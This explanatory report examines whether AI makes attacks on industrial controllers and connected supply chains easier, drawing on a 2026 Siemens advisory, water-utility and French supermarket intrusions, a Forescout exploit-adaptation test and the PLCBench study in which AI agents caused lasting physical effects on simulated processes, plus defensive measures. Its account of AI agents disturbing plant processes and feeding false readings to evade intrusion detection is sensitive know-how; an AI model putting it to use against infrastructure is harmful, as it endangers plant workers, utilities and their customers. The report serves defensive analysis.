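An intruder who enters a plant's network with stolen credentials may eventually gain access to its controllers, meaning the ability to read or change what they store. Causing a lasting physical effect, such as a spoiled batch or a broken pump, takes more than access, and attackers have sometimes spent months inside an industrial network before causing one. News reports of "hacked" controllers often leave out whether the attackers caused a physical effect or only gained access.

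### Why access is not enough

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does not treat a successful change to a controller as proof of physical harm, because such a change may have little or no physical effect. An intruder might be able to change any number stored in the controller of the pea factory's freezing tunnel, but most of the numbers would mean little to anyone who hadn't worked there. One might only count bags for the daily report. Another might affect the freezing, but the controller could soon replace the intruder's value with its own. A change that did take effect might warm the tunnel for only half a minute, which the peas would survive.

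*Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that an attacker needs a hacker's skills to get into an industrial system and an engineer's knowledge to cause a specific physical effect. Past attackers stayed in their targets' networks for as long as seven months before they struck. What they learned there was hard to reuse. A company that makes the same product in two factories may control them quite differently, because the floor plans, regulations and equipment manufacturers differ. In Herley's terms, an attacker who wants a specific physical effect is a Klara, who must repeat most of the work for each plant.

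Industrial controllers vary less than the processes they run. Ten companies held 67 percent of the world market for factory automation in 2019, and Siemens had the largest share. In 2017, attackers at a Saudi oil and gas plant targeted a type of safety device used at 18,000 other sites, although they would have had to modify their malware to use it elsewhere. Knowing a common controller may help an attacker gain access at many plants, but each plant uses it to run a different process.

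Most plants also have safety systems that stop or limit the process when it becomes dangerous. Some are on the network, where an attacker may be able to interfere with them. Others are purely mechanical. A relief valve on a pipeline, for example, opens when the pressure gets too high, and software can't override it. An attacker who doesn't know about such a device may fail to cause any damage, even if the rest of the attack works.

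Cary and Cebul describe several attacks that went wrong. In 2014, spying software was reportedly discovered after it accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant. The Russian military hackers who blacked out Kyiv for several hours in 2016 also tried but failed to disable the grid's protective features. At the Saudi plant, a mistake in the attackers' code made the safety system shut everything down. Without that mistake, they could have done physical damage.

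Safety systems protect people and machinery better than they protect supply chains. A plant that shuts down safely still stops delivering, and its customers run short as they would if equipment had broken, though the plant can probably restart sooner.

### What CSET expected from machine learning

Cary and Cebul expected machine learning to change attacks on industrial systems in three ways. Advanced attackers could use it to model a plant's process and plan attacks that would fail less often. Attackers could also generate false sensor readings that lead a plant to damage itself or its products. They could use machine learning to deceive intrusion-detection software as well, either to hide an attack or to raise so many false alarms that staff stop responding.

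Cary and Cebul judged that modelling the process would "make the good attackers better" and do little for weaker ones. Attackers would still have to steal the plant's data, write code for specialised equipment and get that code to the right place. Cary and Cebul thought only states already able to attack industrial systems would manage all of this. They called their analysis preliminary because there was little public research to draw on. Much of that research came from small test plants, at least one of which lacked the offline mechanical protection that might have prevented damage in a real plant.

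Among AI systems, officials in 2026 worry mostly about language models, which can write code, and agents built on them, which can act by themselves. Neither has to be trained first on data from a particular plant.

### The warning about Siemens controllers

Five US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, jointly warned on 19 August 2026 that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, or short programs, against Siemens controllers in the United States (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The attackers have concentrated on critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. An American pea factory would belong to the food and agriculture sector and depend on at least two of the others for its electricity and water.

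The agencies judge that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working attack tools for industrial systems. They don't estimate the size of the reduction or explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts. They may well have evidence they can't publish, but outsiders can't check either claim. Siemens said the warning described no new vulnerabilities, according to TechCentral.ie. If so, AI has mainly helped these attackers exploit weaknesses that owners could already have dealt with.

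The agencies do not name a country or group. Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*, reports that several of the agencies referred questions to the White House and the NSA, neither of which replied before the article was published.

The agencies assess that the attackers are probably studying their targets and testing their tools so that they can disrupt critical infrastructure later. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance, development and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The attackers have gained some access, but nobody has reported a lasting physical effect. They may never try to cause one, since a government can want the ability to stop another country's factories without having decided to use it.

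Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, told Greig that such preparation is "the first half of an effects operation" and that the rest takes little effort by comparison. The history in Cary and Cebul's report suggests that the rest is hard for many attackers, since it includes several operations that reached the industrial equipment and then failed.

The agencies also warn that a plant's owner may not realise that an outside service company's remote access has exposed the controllers. The pea factory could be in this position if the company that built its freezing tunnel had set up the connection years ago and nobody had reviewed it since. Proctor says most owners don't know they are exposed, but the agencies give no figure.

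### The water utilities

Intruders had attacked American water utilities three weeks before the Siemens warning. On 30 July, Minnesota was investigating attacks on more than 30 water systems, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026). A day later, Lyngaas reported in *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge* (2026) that the attacks had spread to several states. Some utilities had told customers to boil their water and switched their equipment to manual operation.

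By 4 August, utilities in at least 12 states had reported possible intrusions. ABC News' *At least 12 states face cyberattacks on their water systems, sources say* (2026) found no widespread disruption to water supplies or wastewater treatment. In Michigan, state police said all systems had kept operating safely. Elsewhere, several utilities could no longer monitor their connected equipment, and some of it shut down, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*.

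The physical effects were small and apparently brief. A boil-water notice is usually a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone's water was unsafe. Manual operation limited the harm because, as with a mechanical valve, an intruder can't reach it over a network. But running equipment by hand is harder to keep up for weeks, especially at a utility with few staff.

The attacks also reached only a tiny part of the sector. The United States has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Greig puts the number of affected utilities in the dozens, and even 150 would be only about one in a thousand.

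Nobody has shown that AI played a part in the water intrusions. ABC News' sources called Iran the prime suspect, without official confirmation, and its report does not mention AI. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* also describes the link to Iran as a suspicion. The connection with AI comes from the August Siemens warning. Greig notes that federal agencies had said in July that hackers affiliated with Iran were targeting controllers from several makers, including Siemens, and says the August warning appears to extend the same campaign beyond water. That may be right, but the agencies have not attributed the Siemens activity to anyone, so the water intrusions don't belong in a count of AI attacks.

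### Spoiled food at hundreds of supermarkets

An attack in France in October 2026 did much clearer physical harm. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reports that attackers made supermarket refrigeration units defrost overnight, spoiling fresh food. AFP's *French supermarket chains say cyberattack forced refrigerator shutdown* names Intermarché and Coopérative U as the main chains involved. French media first counted fewer than 400 affected shops. The government later put the number at 700, but the finance minister saw no risk to the country's food supplies, according to Associated Press' *Cyberattack targeting refrigeration systems hits 700 supermarkets, French government says* (2026).

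Martin mentions no use of AI, but the case is relevant to what AI would have to do. Cary and Cebul argued that differences between plants are a natural barrier to repeating an attack. That barrier hardly existed here, because the shops reportedly used refrigeration equipment from the same supplier for the same purpose. Cary and Cebul also expected attacks that could work at many sites to disrupt more often than they destroyed. The French attack falls between the two, because it destroyed food but, as far as anyone has reported, no machinery.

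The pea factory's custom-built freezing tunnel may be harder to attack in this way than the ordinary freezer cabinets that shops keep its peas in. But an attack on the cabinets could still hurt the factory, because if hundreds of shops can't keep food frozen, they will stop ordering peas until the repairs are done. A shared supplier gave the attackers scale here, as it did in the attacks on software packages.

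### Forescout's experiment

In a laboratory test, the security company Forescout used AI to help adapt a working attack from one model of controller to another. This took about eight and a half hours and $536 in AI fees, ITPro reports. However, the researchers had to steer the AI away from dead ends and supply knowledge it lacked, and Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain." Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, also reports significant hurdles for anyone without such guidance.

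TechRadar's *AI is getting closer to being able to exploit OT* sums up the result as possible but "not yet worth the trouble." The main reason is the shortage of specialists who could work with the AI for a working day, not money. An attacker would pay the $536 only once for each model of controller, which comes to 54 cents per plant if a thousand plants use it. Anyone with such a specialist already had a good chance of doing the job without AI, though probably more slowly.

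The result may understate what AI can do now, because Forescout used Claude Opus 4.6, which has several stronger successors. Nobody has published a repeat of the experiment with one of them, so it is unclear how much help it would still need from researchers.

The experiment also destroyed some of the hardware by accident, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so this detail deserves some caution. If it is accurate, cheaper tools in less skilled hands could cause more accidental damage, making attacks less precise. A spy who accidentally breaks a controller in a real plant loses access and alerts the owner, but the owner is also left with a broken controller.

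### PLCBench

Forescout's experiment was about gaining control of a device. Zhou and colleagues, at universities in China and Britain, tested whether an AI agent that can already reach a controller can cause a lasting physical effect by itself. They ran 240 trials with five families of AI models, using real commercial controllers connected to simulated industrial processes. The agents succeeded in 75 trials, or 31 percent.

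| Furthest point the agent reached | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No usable communication with the controller | 98 | 41% |
| Communication, but no change that mattered to the process | 5 | 2% |
| A change that mattered, but no lasting effect of the intended kind | 62 | 26% |
| The intended lasting effect | 75 | 31% |

The table separates access from effect. In 137 trials the agent changed something that mattered to the process, and in 75 of those it went on to cause the intended lasting effect. The overall success rate is the product of the two shares:

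$$\frac{137}{240} \times \frac{75}{137} \approx 0.57 \times 0.55 \approx 0.31$$

Reporting only the first share would have given a success rate of 57 percent, nearly twice the true one. The trials give some support to Proctor's view that the second half of an operation takes little effort, because the agents worked without an engineer's help and took about half an hour per trial on average. But the agents failed at this stage 45 percent of the time, and in a real plant each failure might have set off an alarm or drawn an operator's attention.

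The agents succeeded more often when they could observe more of what the process was doing, as Cary and Cebul would have expected, but they still sometimes succeeded when they could observe less. Their success rate after a relevant change was 64 percent with more information and 44 percent with less. If they had reached that stage equally often in both cases, their overall success rates would have been about 37 and 25 percent, respectively.

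The agents succeeded at least once with each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, so the result doesn't depend on one weak device. The 31 percent figure is an average across five models, and the best of them may have done much better.

Still, Zhou and colleagues tested the agents under easier conditions than an attacker would normally face. They gave the agents access to the controller's network, which a real attacker would first have to gain, and told them in general terms what the process was. The process was a simplified simulation. A real plant has more parts, more interactions between them and often mechanical protection, and its staff may check a machine that sounds wrong. The result is good evidence that agents can work out how to disturb a simple process, but much weaker evidence that they could damage a refinery.

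### Whether weaker attackers have gained

Cary and Cebul's specific prediction remains untested in public. Neither the Siemens warning nor the two experiments involve an attacker who first modelled a plant's process from the plant's own data. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on Cary and Cebul's broader argument that AI would not replace industrial expertise.

One of the obstacles they listed, writing code for specialised equipment, has clearly shrunk. The US agencies describe AI writing such code in real operations, and the agents in PLCBench did it well enough to communicate with the controller in 142 of 240 trials. The other obstacles have shrunk less. Forescout's researchers still needed their own expertise, and attackers still have to get into the plant's network and stay there unnoticed.

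If a capable state is behind the Siemens activity, AI has made a good attacker faster, which is what Cary and Cebul predicted for a different technique. The activity would contradict CSET's findings if amateurs were responsible, because AI would then have let them attempt something that used to be beyond them. The agencies' statement about reduced expertise suggests that they are worried about amateurs too, but without an attribution nobody outside government can tell who is responsible.

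Weaker attackers seem to have improved more at gaining access than Cary and Cebul expected. The only evidence of a similar gain in their ability to cause lasting physical effects comes from simulations, including AISI's Cooling Tower range, which Claude Mythos Preview eventually completed.

### Britain's two-year warning

On 3 November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the country would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. In its announcement, *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations with old weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. The agency considers China the state best equipped for such attacks, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026).

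Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC thinks it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. British intelligence analysts generally use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90 percent. The forecast is less bold than it sounds, because a single such attack would fulfil it and there will be many opportunities for one.

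Horne said in a lecture that the agency had handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. RUSI is the think tank that hosted the lecture. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* gives a similar number for a much shorter period, probably by mistake. About three quarters of the incidents seemed to involve states, which leaves around 50 a year, or 100 over two years, that might be the work of criminals. If each had just a 2 percent chance of being a ransomware attack with AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one would be

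$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 0.87$$

The agency's forecast is therefore quite plausible even if AI-powered malware stays rare. It could also come true without physical damage, because critical infrastructure includes hospitals and banks, and ransomware usually locks office computers. For example, an attack that used AI to encrypt a hospital's patient records would fulfil the forecast without affecting any industrial controllers. People may even disagree about whether the forecast has come true, because "AI-powered" is used loosely and it is hard to prove that AI wrote a piece of code.

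There is stronger reason to doubt the more alarming reading, that AI helps attackers cause blackouts or damage plants. Constantin notes that most successful attacks in the year under review still used familiar methods. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports the review's prediction that AI will extend existing tactics more than find entirely new flaws. Only a week earlier, governments and companies had been rushing to install updates after researchers used AI to find two critical flaws in a programming language behind 70 percent of websites. But attackers can't learn how a power station works from flaws like these.

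Experienced attackers also fail. Britain and the European Union blame Russia's FSB security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off electricity to 500,000 people. If a state intelligence service can fail with its own specialists, a criminal with an AI agent may do no better.

Horne's argument is strongest for old equipment with known flaws. He had predicted in June that hackers would use AI to exploit such equipment at scale by 2028. Factories and utilities replace industrial computers slowly, so many of those running in 2028 will be ones already installed today, with whatever weaknesses they have now. He also cited the French refrigerators as an example of how easily hostile actors can exploit civilian infrastructure, but those attackers may not have needed AI.

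## Whether real attacks have become more frequent

Horne's forecast is about future attacks. It is hard to say whether AI has already made attacks more common, because people cite three different measures as evidence. The first is what models can do in tests, where GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest range in every completed run. The second is the number of software flaws that researchers find and fix. The third is the number of successful attacks on real organisations, which is the only direct measure but has the worst data.

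Each quantity can change without the others. Suppose an AI model finds an old flaw in the pea factory's label program and the software house fixes it. The count of known flaws goes up by one, although the program is now safer, and the number of attacks may not change. But the fix gives attackers a hint of what was wrong, so a factory that waits until after the harvest to install the fix may be in more danger than before anyone found the flaw.

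### Flaws found, fixed and exploited

Public disclosures of flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Greig's account of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Submissions to the main US database of flaws had already risen by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. At that pace, disclosures would have risen by 16 percent over the seven months, but they rose by 113 percent.

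Microsoft's monthly updates show the same surge. *Microsoft's Patching* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the company fixed 570 flaws in July and about 620 in August, both records at the time. In September it fixed 974, including two that attackers were already exploiting, according to *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities* (Kapko, 2026). Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable said AI was "creating larger haystacks, but it isn't finding more needles." Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, another security company, told customers that it had not yet seen a corresponding spike in active exploits.

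Three weeks later, Google counted 141 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was up by about two thirds. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's increase as almost 100 percent, perhaps because it compares different periods. An increase of either size is still compatible with what Childs and Narang saw, because Google attributes it to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that were already public, and found no flood of attacks on unknown ones.

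The security company VulnCheck counted nearly 500 exploited flaws in six months, more than three times Google's total. Google counted flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within its period, while VulnCheck counted every flaw it added to its catalogue, which can include older ones. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws (1.3 percent) that VulnCheck attributes to AI-assisted discovery, about the same share as for flaws in general. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) cites research that found a similar long-run share of flaws exploited, 3,769 out of 253,912 (1.5 percent).

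Even with a share this small, the number of exploited flaws would double if the total number of flaws doubled and the share stayed constant. But in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found about 200 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication, roughly as many as before.

Figures for speed are even harder to compare, and faster attacks are not necessarily more frequent. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses data from the security company Rapid7. If 71 percent starts within a week, the median must be less than a week, so the two companies can't be describing the same set of flaws.

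All of these figures count exploited flaws, not victims. A flaw that a spy uses once adds as much to the total as one that a gang uses against ten thousand firms, so attacks could multiply without the total rising. Figures for breaches are more relevant, but some of them are only shares. According to Mishcon de Reya, the telecoms company Verizon found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. That share could rise without any increase in such breaches, for example if they made up 20 out of 100 breaches one year and 20 out of 65 the next.

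### What officials said, from June to November

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes countries jointly warned in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), "The timeline is not years, it is months." The line follows a sentence about AI transforming the *capabilities* of both attackers and defenders, though news reports often quote it as a forecast of attacks. The agencies gave no number of attacks against which to check it. AISI's test results arguably confirmed the part about attackers' capabilities in less than six months. The agencies also singled out operational systems with long update cycles, where delays in installing fixes would matter more as attackers got faster.

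The British agency gave a more specific warning on 3 November, when Horne launched its annual review and spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet observed a rise in exploitation to match the rise in known flaws.

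The review's own figures had fallen from the previous year. The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026) gives the new totals, and Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives the earlier ones.

| Count | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed in a month | 5,045 (January 2026) | 10,740 (August 2026) | +113% |
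| Flaws exploited, monthly average (Google) | 10.6 (2025) | 17.6 (January to August 2026) | +67% |
| Incidents the NCSC handled | 429 (year to August 2025) | 337 (year to August 2026) | −21% |
| "Nationally significant" incidents | 204 (year to August 2025) | 80 (year to August 2026) | −61% |

The 61 percent fall in nationally significant incidents does not mean that Britain became safer by the same amount. There had been only 89 in the year to August 2024, so the 204 may have been unusually high. The label also covers several grades of severity, and only 18 of the 204 were "highly significant", which CPO Magazine's *UK NCSC Annual Report* says means a serious impact on, for example, the government or essential services. Nationally significant incidents made up nearly half of the 429 the agency handled in the earlier year but only a quarter of the 337 in the later one, so either the mix of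 incidents changed a great deal or the agency now classifies them differently. The 337 are also incidents that needed the agency's support, which may be a narrower group than the 429 it handled.

The totals also don't reflect the size of the harm. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover counts as one incident, but the company reported about £196 million in direct costs from it, and the NCSC thinks the stoppage helped hold Britain's economic growth to 0.1 percent in the third quarter of that year.

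The NCSC's review covers the year to 31 August 2026. On 24 November the agency published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The review's figures end before that period, so they can neither confirm nor contradict the reported rise.

Organisations in several sectors reported attacks by AI agents running on software designed for authorised security testing. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agents exploited no new weaknesses and their tools gave attackers no new abilities. The agents worked faster and more thoroughly than people, and cost little to run. The NCSC thinks basic precautions would have prevented nearly everything it saw. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that some attacks caused downtime and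 others gave the intruders a foothold.

The reported rise is the best official evidence so far that AI has made real attacks more frequent. It fits an earlier assessment in which the NCSC predicted that AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes by 2027. But the agency gave no figures for the rise, and a marked increase could be from five incidents to twenty or from 500 to 2,000. Many of the incidents also seem to have been attempts, and the agency didn't say what share succeeded.

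An independent count also suggests that attacks have become more frequent. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, recorded 1,371 cyber incidents from July to September, more than in any earlier quarter (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Some security firms said they were turning clients away. However, the regulator's total for all data incidents, which includes emails sent to the wrong person, also reached a record 4,604, so organisations may simply have become more willing to report. The quarter also began two months before the rise that the NCSC described, and the regulator's figures don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

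### Factories, hauliers and utilities

Horne's figure of more than 200 incidents in the year to May 2026 is the closest thing to a count for this part of the economy, but it can't show a trend without a comparable figure for an earlier year. The figure includes what Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* calls the "supporting ecosystem", so an attack on a power company's supplier could count as well as one on the power company. If the NCSC counts incidents the same way in its annual review, infrastructure and its suppliers account for around half of the incidents it handles.

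These totals don't list manufacturing or logistics separately, so a food factory or a haulier can't tell from them whether its own risk has risen. The software figures help little, because about a third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's catalogue were in systems for managing websites, and attacks on those can increase without more attacks on freezing tunnels. The reports from American water utilities don't help either, since they covered *possible* intrusions with no known use of AI.

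Attacks on small suppliers are probably the least likely to be reported. Whitehouse quotes a City of London Police assessment in which small and medium-sized firms made 175 reports in a year, 54 percent of the total, although they make up nearly all British businesses. Attackers may prefer bigger firms, but it is at least as likely that many small firms don't report attacks. A small haulier that loses a week's bookings, for example, may restore the files and never call the police.

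### Why the counts are weak

The number of AI-assisted attacks in any official count is a product of four things:

$$C = A \times s \times r \times d$$

Here $A$ is the true number of attacks, $s$ is the share in which the attacker used AI, $r$ is the share of those that victims report, and $d$ is the share of the reported ones in which somebody recognises the AI. A rise in any of the four could raise $C$. If investigators recognised AI in 20 percent of reported cases instead of 10 percent, $C$ would double even if $A$, $s$ and $r$ stayed the same.

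Victims have little reason to report attacks, since publicity can drive away customers and invite lawsuits. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in its latest year, but its early warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a suspected intrusion. Some of those alerts were surely false alarms, and some of the victims in the 1,831 reports may have been alerted first. Even so, the gap suggests that many intrusions go unreported. Under-reporting hides the number of attacks but would not distort the trend if $r$ stayed the same. However, $r$ may have risen, because the warnings of 2026 could have made companies more willing to report.

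It is hard to establish after an attack whether AI was used, because the model doesn't run on the victim's computers. The victim sees a login or a stolen file, which looks the same whether a person or an AI was responsible. The clearest evidence has come from AI developers checking their own records, as Anthropic did with the 2025 espionage campaign. Outsiders can't easily check such evidence, and ICAEW, a British accountancy body, noted complaints that Anthropic had published too little for experts to confirm its account. Developers' records will also cover a smaller share of attacks as attackers switch to open models, which they can run without any developer watching. In its November statement, the NCSC attributed the rise partly to cheap open models.

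The AI agents that the NCSC described are currently noisy, so defenders detect them easily. Their attacks are therefore probably overrepresented among known attacks, compared with those of careful human intruders. The agency warns that future versions may be stealthier, in which case the number of detected attacks could fall while the actual number rose.

Much of the remaining data comes from companies that sell protection. The headline finding of a survey by Darktrace (2026), which sells AI-based defences, was that 87 percent of security professionals were seeing more AI-driven threats. The respondents had no reliable way of knowing which threats were AI-driven, and the figure doesn't measure how large the increase was. Official sources aren't fully independent of the industry either, as the NCSC lists industry knowledge among the sources for its assessment *Artificial intelligence and cyber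 intrusion*. VulnCheck, Tenable and Trend Micro also sell security, but all three published findings that made the threat look smaller. Those findings deserve some extra weight because they run against the companies' commercial interest.

### What a better measure would record

A better measure would be a yearly survey of a fixed list of organisations, such as a random sample of food manufacturers, hauliers and water companies, asking each whether it had been attacked. This would show what share of them were attacked, which a count of reports cannot show. For each attack, the survey would record separately whether the intruder only tried to get in, got in, stopped operations or caused physical damage, and how long customers went without deliveries. It would also record whether a fix had been available, to test the NCSC's view that attackers are mostly exploiting long-neglected weaknesses.

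AI use would need its own entry, giving the stage of the attack at which the intruder used AI and the evidence for this. Records from a developer or a seized server are much stronger evidence than an analyst's impression of the code. The entry would also have to allow "unknown", which would probably be a common answer.

If 2 percent of firms suffered a serious intrusion in a year, a survey would need about 1,100 firms each year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling to 4 percent, and about 3,800 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 3 percent. It would still miss intrusions that the firms had not noticed. Decoy computers could fill part of that gap, because they record every attempt to enter them and don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. They would measure indiscriminate attacks well but targeted ones poorly, because a spy who has chosen a particular power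 company has no reason to touch a decoy elsewhere.

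## What protects connected supply chains, and what AI adds

The NCSC thinks basic precautions can stop most AI-assisted attacks, but a firm in a connected supply chain still has to choose the right precautions for each connection. For example, a list of software components doesn't help when the packaging film runs out, and spare stock doesn't keep an intruder out of the freezing tunnel's controller.

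### Shared software

A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions in a form computers can search. When someone publishes a flaw in a package, the software house that makes the pea factory's label program can check its lists within minutes to see whether the program contains the flawed package. Without a list, the factory has to ask every supplier and wait for answers.

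Lists are often less complete than they look. Some suppliers list only the packages they chose themselves and omit everything those packages rely on. Because indirect dependencies far outnumber direct ones, such a list would include roughly a fifth of the components in a typical npm program and 4 percent in a Maven one. Even a complete list can't reveal tampering that nobody has noticed. SolarWinds customers' lists would have shown the expected version of Orion, with no sign that it had been altered.

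Proof of origin is meant to catch tampering. The system that turns source code into a finished program signs a statement identifying the code it used, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the program. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password and publishes from another computer can't produce that statement. But the SolarWinds intruders added their code inside the company's own production process, so the update carried a genuine signature. Two independent parties could expose that kind of tampering by building the same program and comparing the results. They would still miss malicious changes to the source code, because both would build from the same altered code.

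Delayed adoption means waiting a few days before installing a new version, so that others have time to find problems. A week's wait would have kept out the altered Nx releases, which were available for only a few hours, but not the compromised SolarWinds update, which went undetected for months. Waiting also delays fixes, so a firm has to make an exception for those that address flaws attackers are already exploiting.

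AI could do some of the inspection during the wait. NCSC New Zealand's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* suggests that developers consider using advanced models to look for flaws, including in open-source components, before a software update.

### Remote access

The best protection for a controller is to have no route to it from the internet. NCSC New Zealand lists minimising the number of exposed systems among the most effective ways to reduce attacks, and an official letter summarised by the law firm Wiggin urges organisations to question whether systems need to be exposed at all. This defence works well against automated attacks because it doesn't depend on speed, and an AI agent that can exploit a flaw in minutes still has to reach the equipment.

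The factory still needs the freezing tunnel's builder to diagnose faults remotely, but it can have the builder's engineers connect through a gateway computer that the factory controls. Each engineer has a personal account and a second proof of identity, factory staff open the connection when there is work to do, and the gateway gives access only to the tunnel. Some plants go further and install hardware that sends readings out but lets nothing in, so remote engineers can see a fault but cannot correct it.

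If the builder needs 20 two-hour sessions a year, the connection is open for 40 hours, or less than half a percent of the time. That stops an intruder who tries the connection at a random moment, but not one who waits inside the builder's network for the next session. If the intruder controls the engineer's own computer, the second proof of identity may not help either, because the engineer will supply it. The gateway would still keep the intruder away from the rest of the plant, but it doesn't protect against malware on a laptop that a visiting engineer plugs in.

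Small customers may struggle to get such terms from a supplier they can't replace. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government asked firms to build the requirements of Cyber Essentials, a British certificate of basic security, into their supply chains. A certificate shows that a supplier had sensible precautions when it was assessed, but someone may have broken in since.

### Why a plant cannot patch like a software firm

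Fixing software is harder in a factory than at a software firm, which can release a fix one day and withdraw it the next if it causes trouble. A plant's equipment may be so old that its maker no longer writes fixes for it, and installing a fix can mean stopping production. Engineers approved the alarms and emergency stops with a particular version of the software, so a new version may need to be tested and approved again before it is used. A faulty update could also warm the freezing tunnel, just as an attacker could. The factory therefore can't simply let an AI agent install fixes overnight. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a British official's view that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers.

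Wang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, measured patching delays on more than 100,000 industrial devices that were visible from the internet. Fewer than 30 percent were patched within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. The figure is old and may not apply to devices hidden from the internet, though their owners have less reason to patch quickly.

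A simple model shows how much the maintenance schedule matters. If a plant stops every $T$ days and fixes come out at random times, the average wait is $T/2$, and the share of fixes still waiting after $t$ days is

$$1 - \frac{t}{T}$$

If a plant installs fixes only at a yearly stop, the average wait is six months, and 78 percent of fixes would still be waiting after 80 days, VulnCheck's median time to known exploitation in early 2026. With a stop every three months, the share would fall to 12 percent. Attackers exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred, so most of these waits do no harm. A plant that knows which flaws attackers are using can make an extra stop to fix those, or block the route to the affected machine until the next planned stop.

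### Deliveries

Spare stock protects a factory from attacks on firms whose security it can't influence. If the pea factory holds film for $s$ days and its supplier stops for $d$ days, the factory stands idle for

$$\max(0,\; d - s)$$

days. Ten days of film would have covered an interruption as long as Maersk's rebuilding after NotPetya, but less than a quarter of the six-week delays at FedEx. Utilities can take months to recover from an attack, according to POWER Magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), which Siemens Energy, a supplier to the industry, contributed. Few firms can afford that much stock, and fresh food would spoil first.

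A second supplier helps for longer, and customers with many suppliers came through NotPetya well. But suppliers can fail together if they share software. Suppose that in a given period each of $k$ suppliers has a chance $p$ of stopping for reasons of its own, and there is a chance $c$ that a shared program fails and stops them all. The chance that the factory gets no film is then

$$c + (1-c)\,p^{k}$$

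If $p$ is 5 percent and $c$ is 1 percent, both invented values, the chance is about 6 percent with one supplier, 1.25 percent with two and 1 percent with five. Once it has two suppliers, the factory would gain more from adding one that uses different software than from adding three more that use the same software.

Manual operation keeps some work going when the computers can't be trusted, as it did at Maersk and at some American water utilities. Staff need printed settings, customer lists and practice, since the last person who ran a pump by hand may have retired. Manual operation also suits some equipment better than others. A person can open a valve every hour, but could hardly correct the air temperature in a freezing tunnel as steadily as a controller does.

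### Project Glasswing

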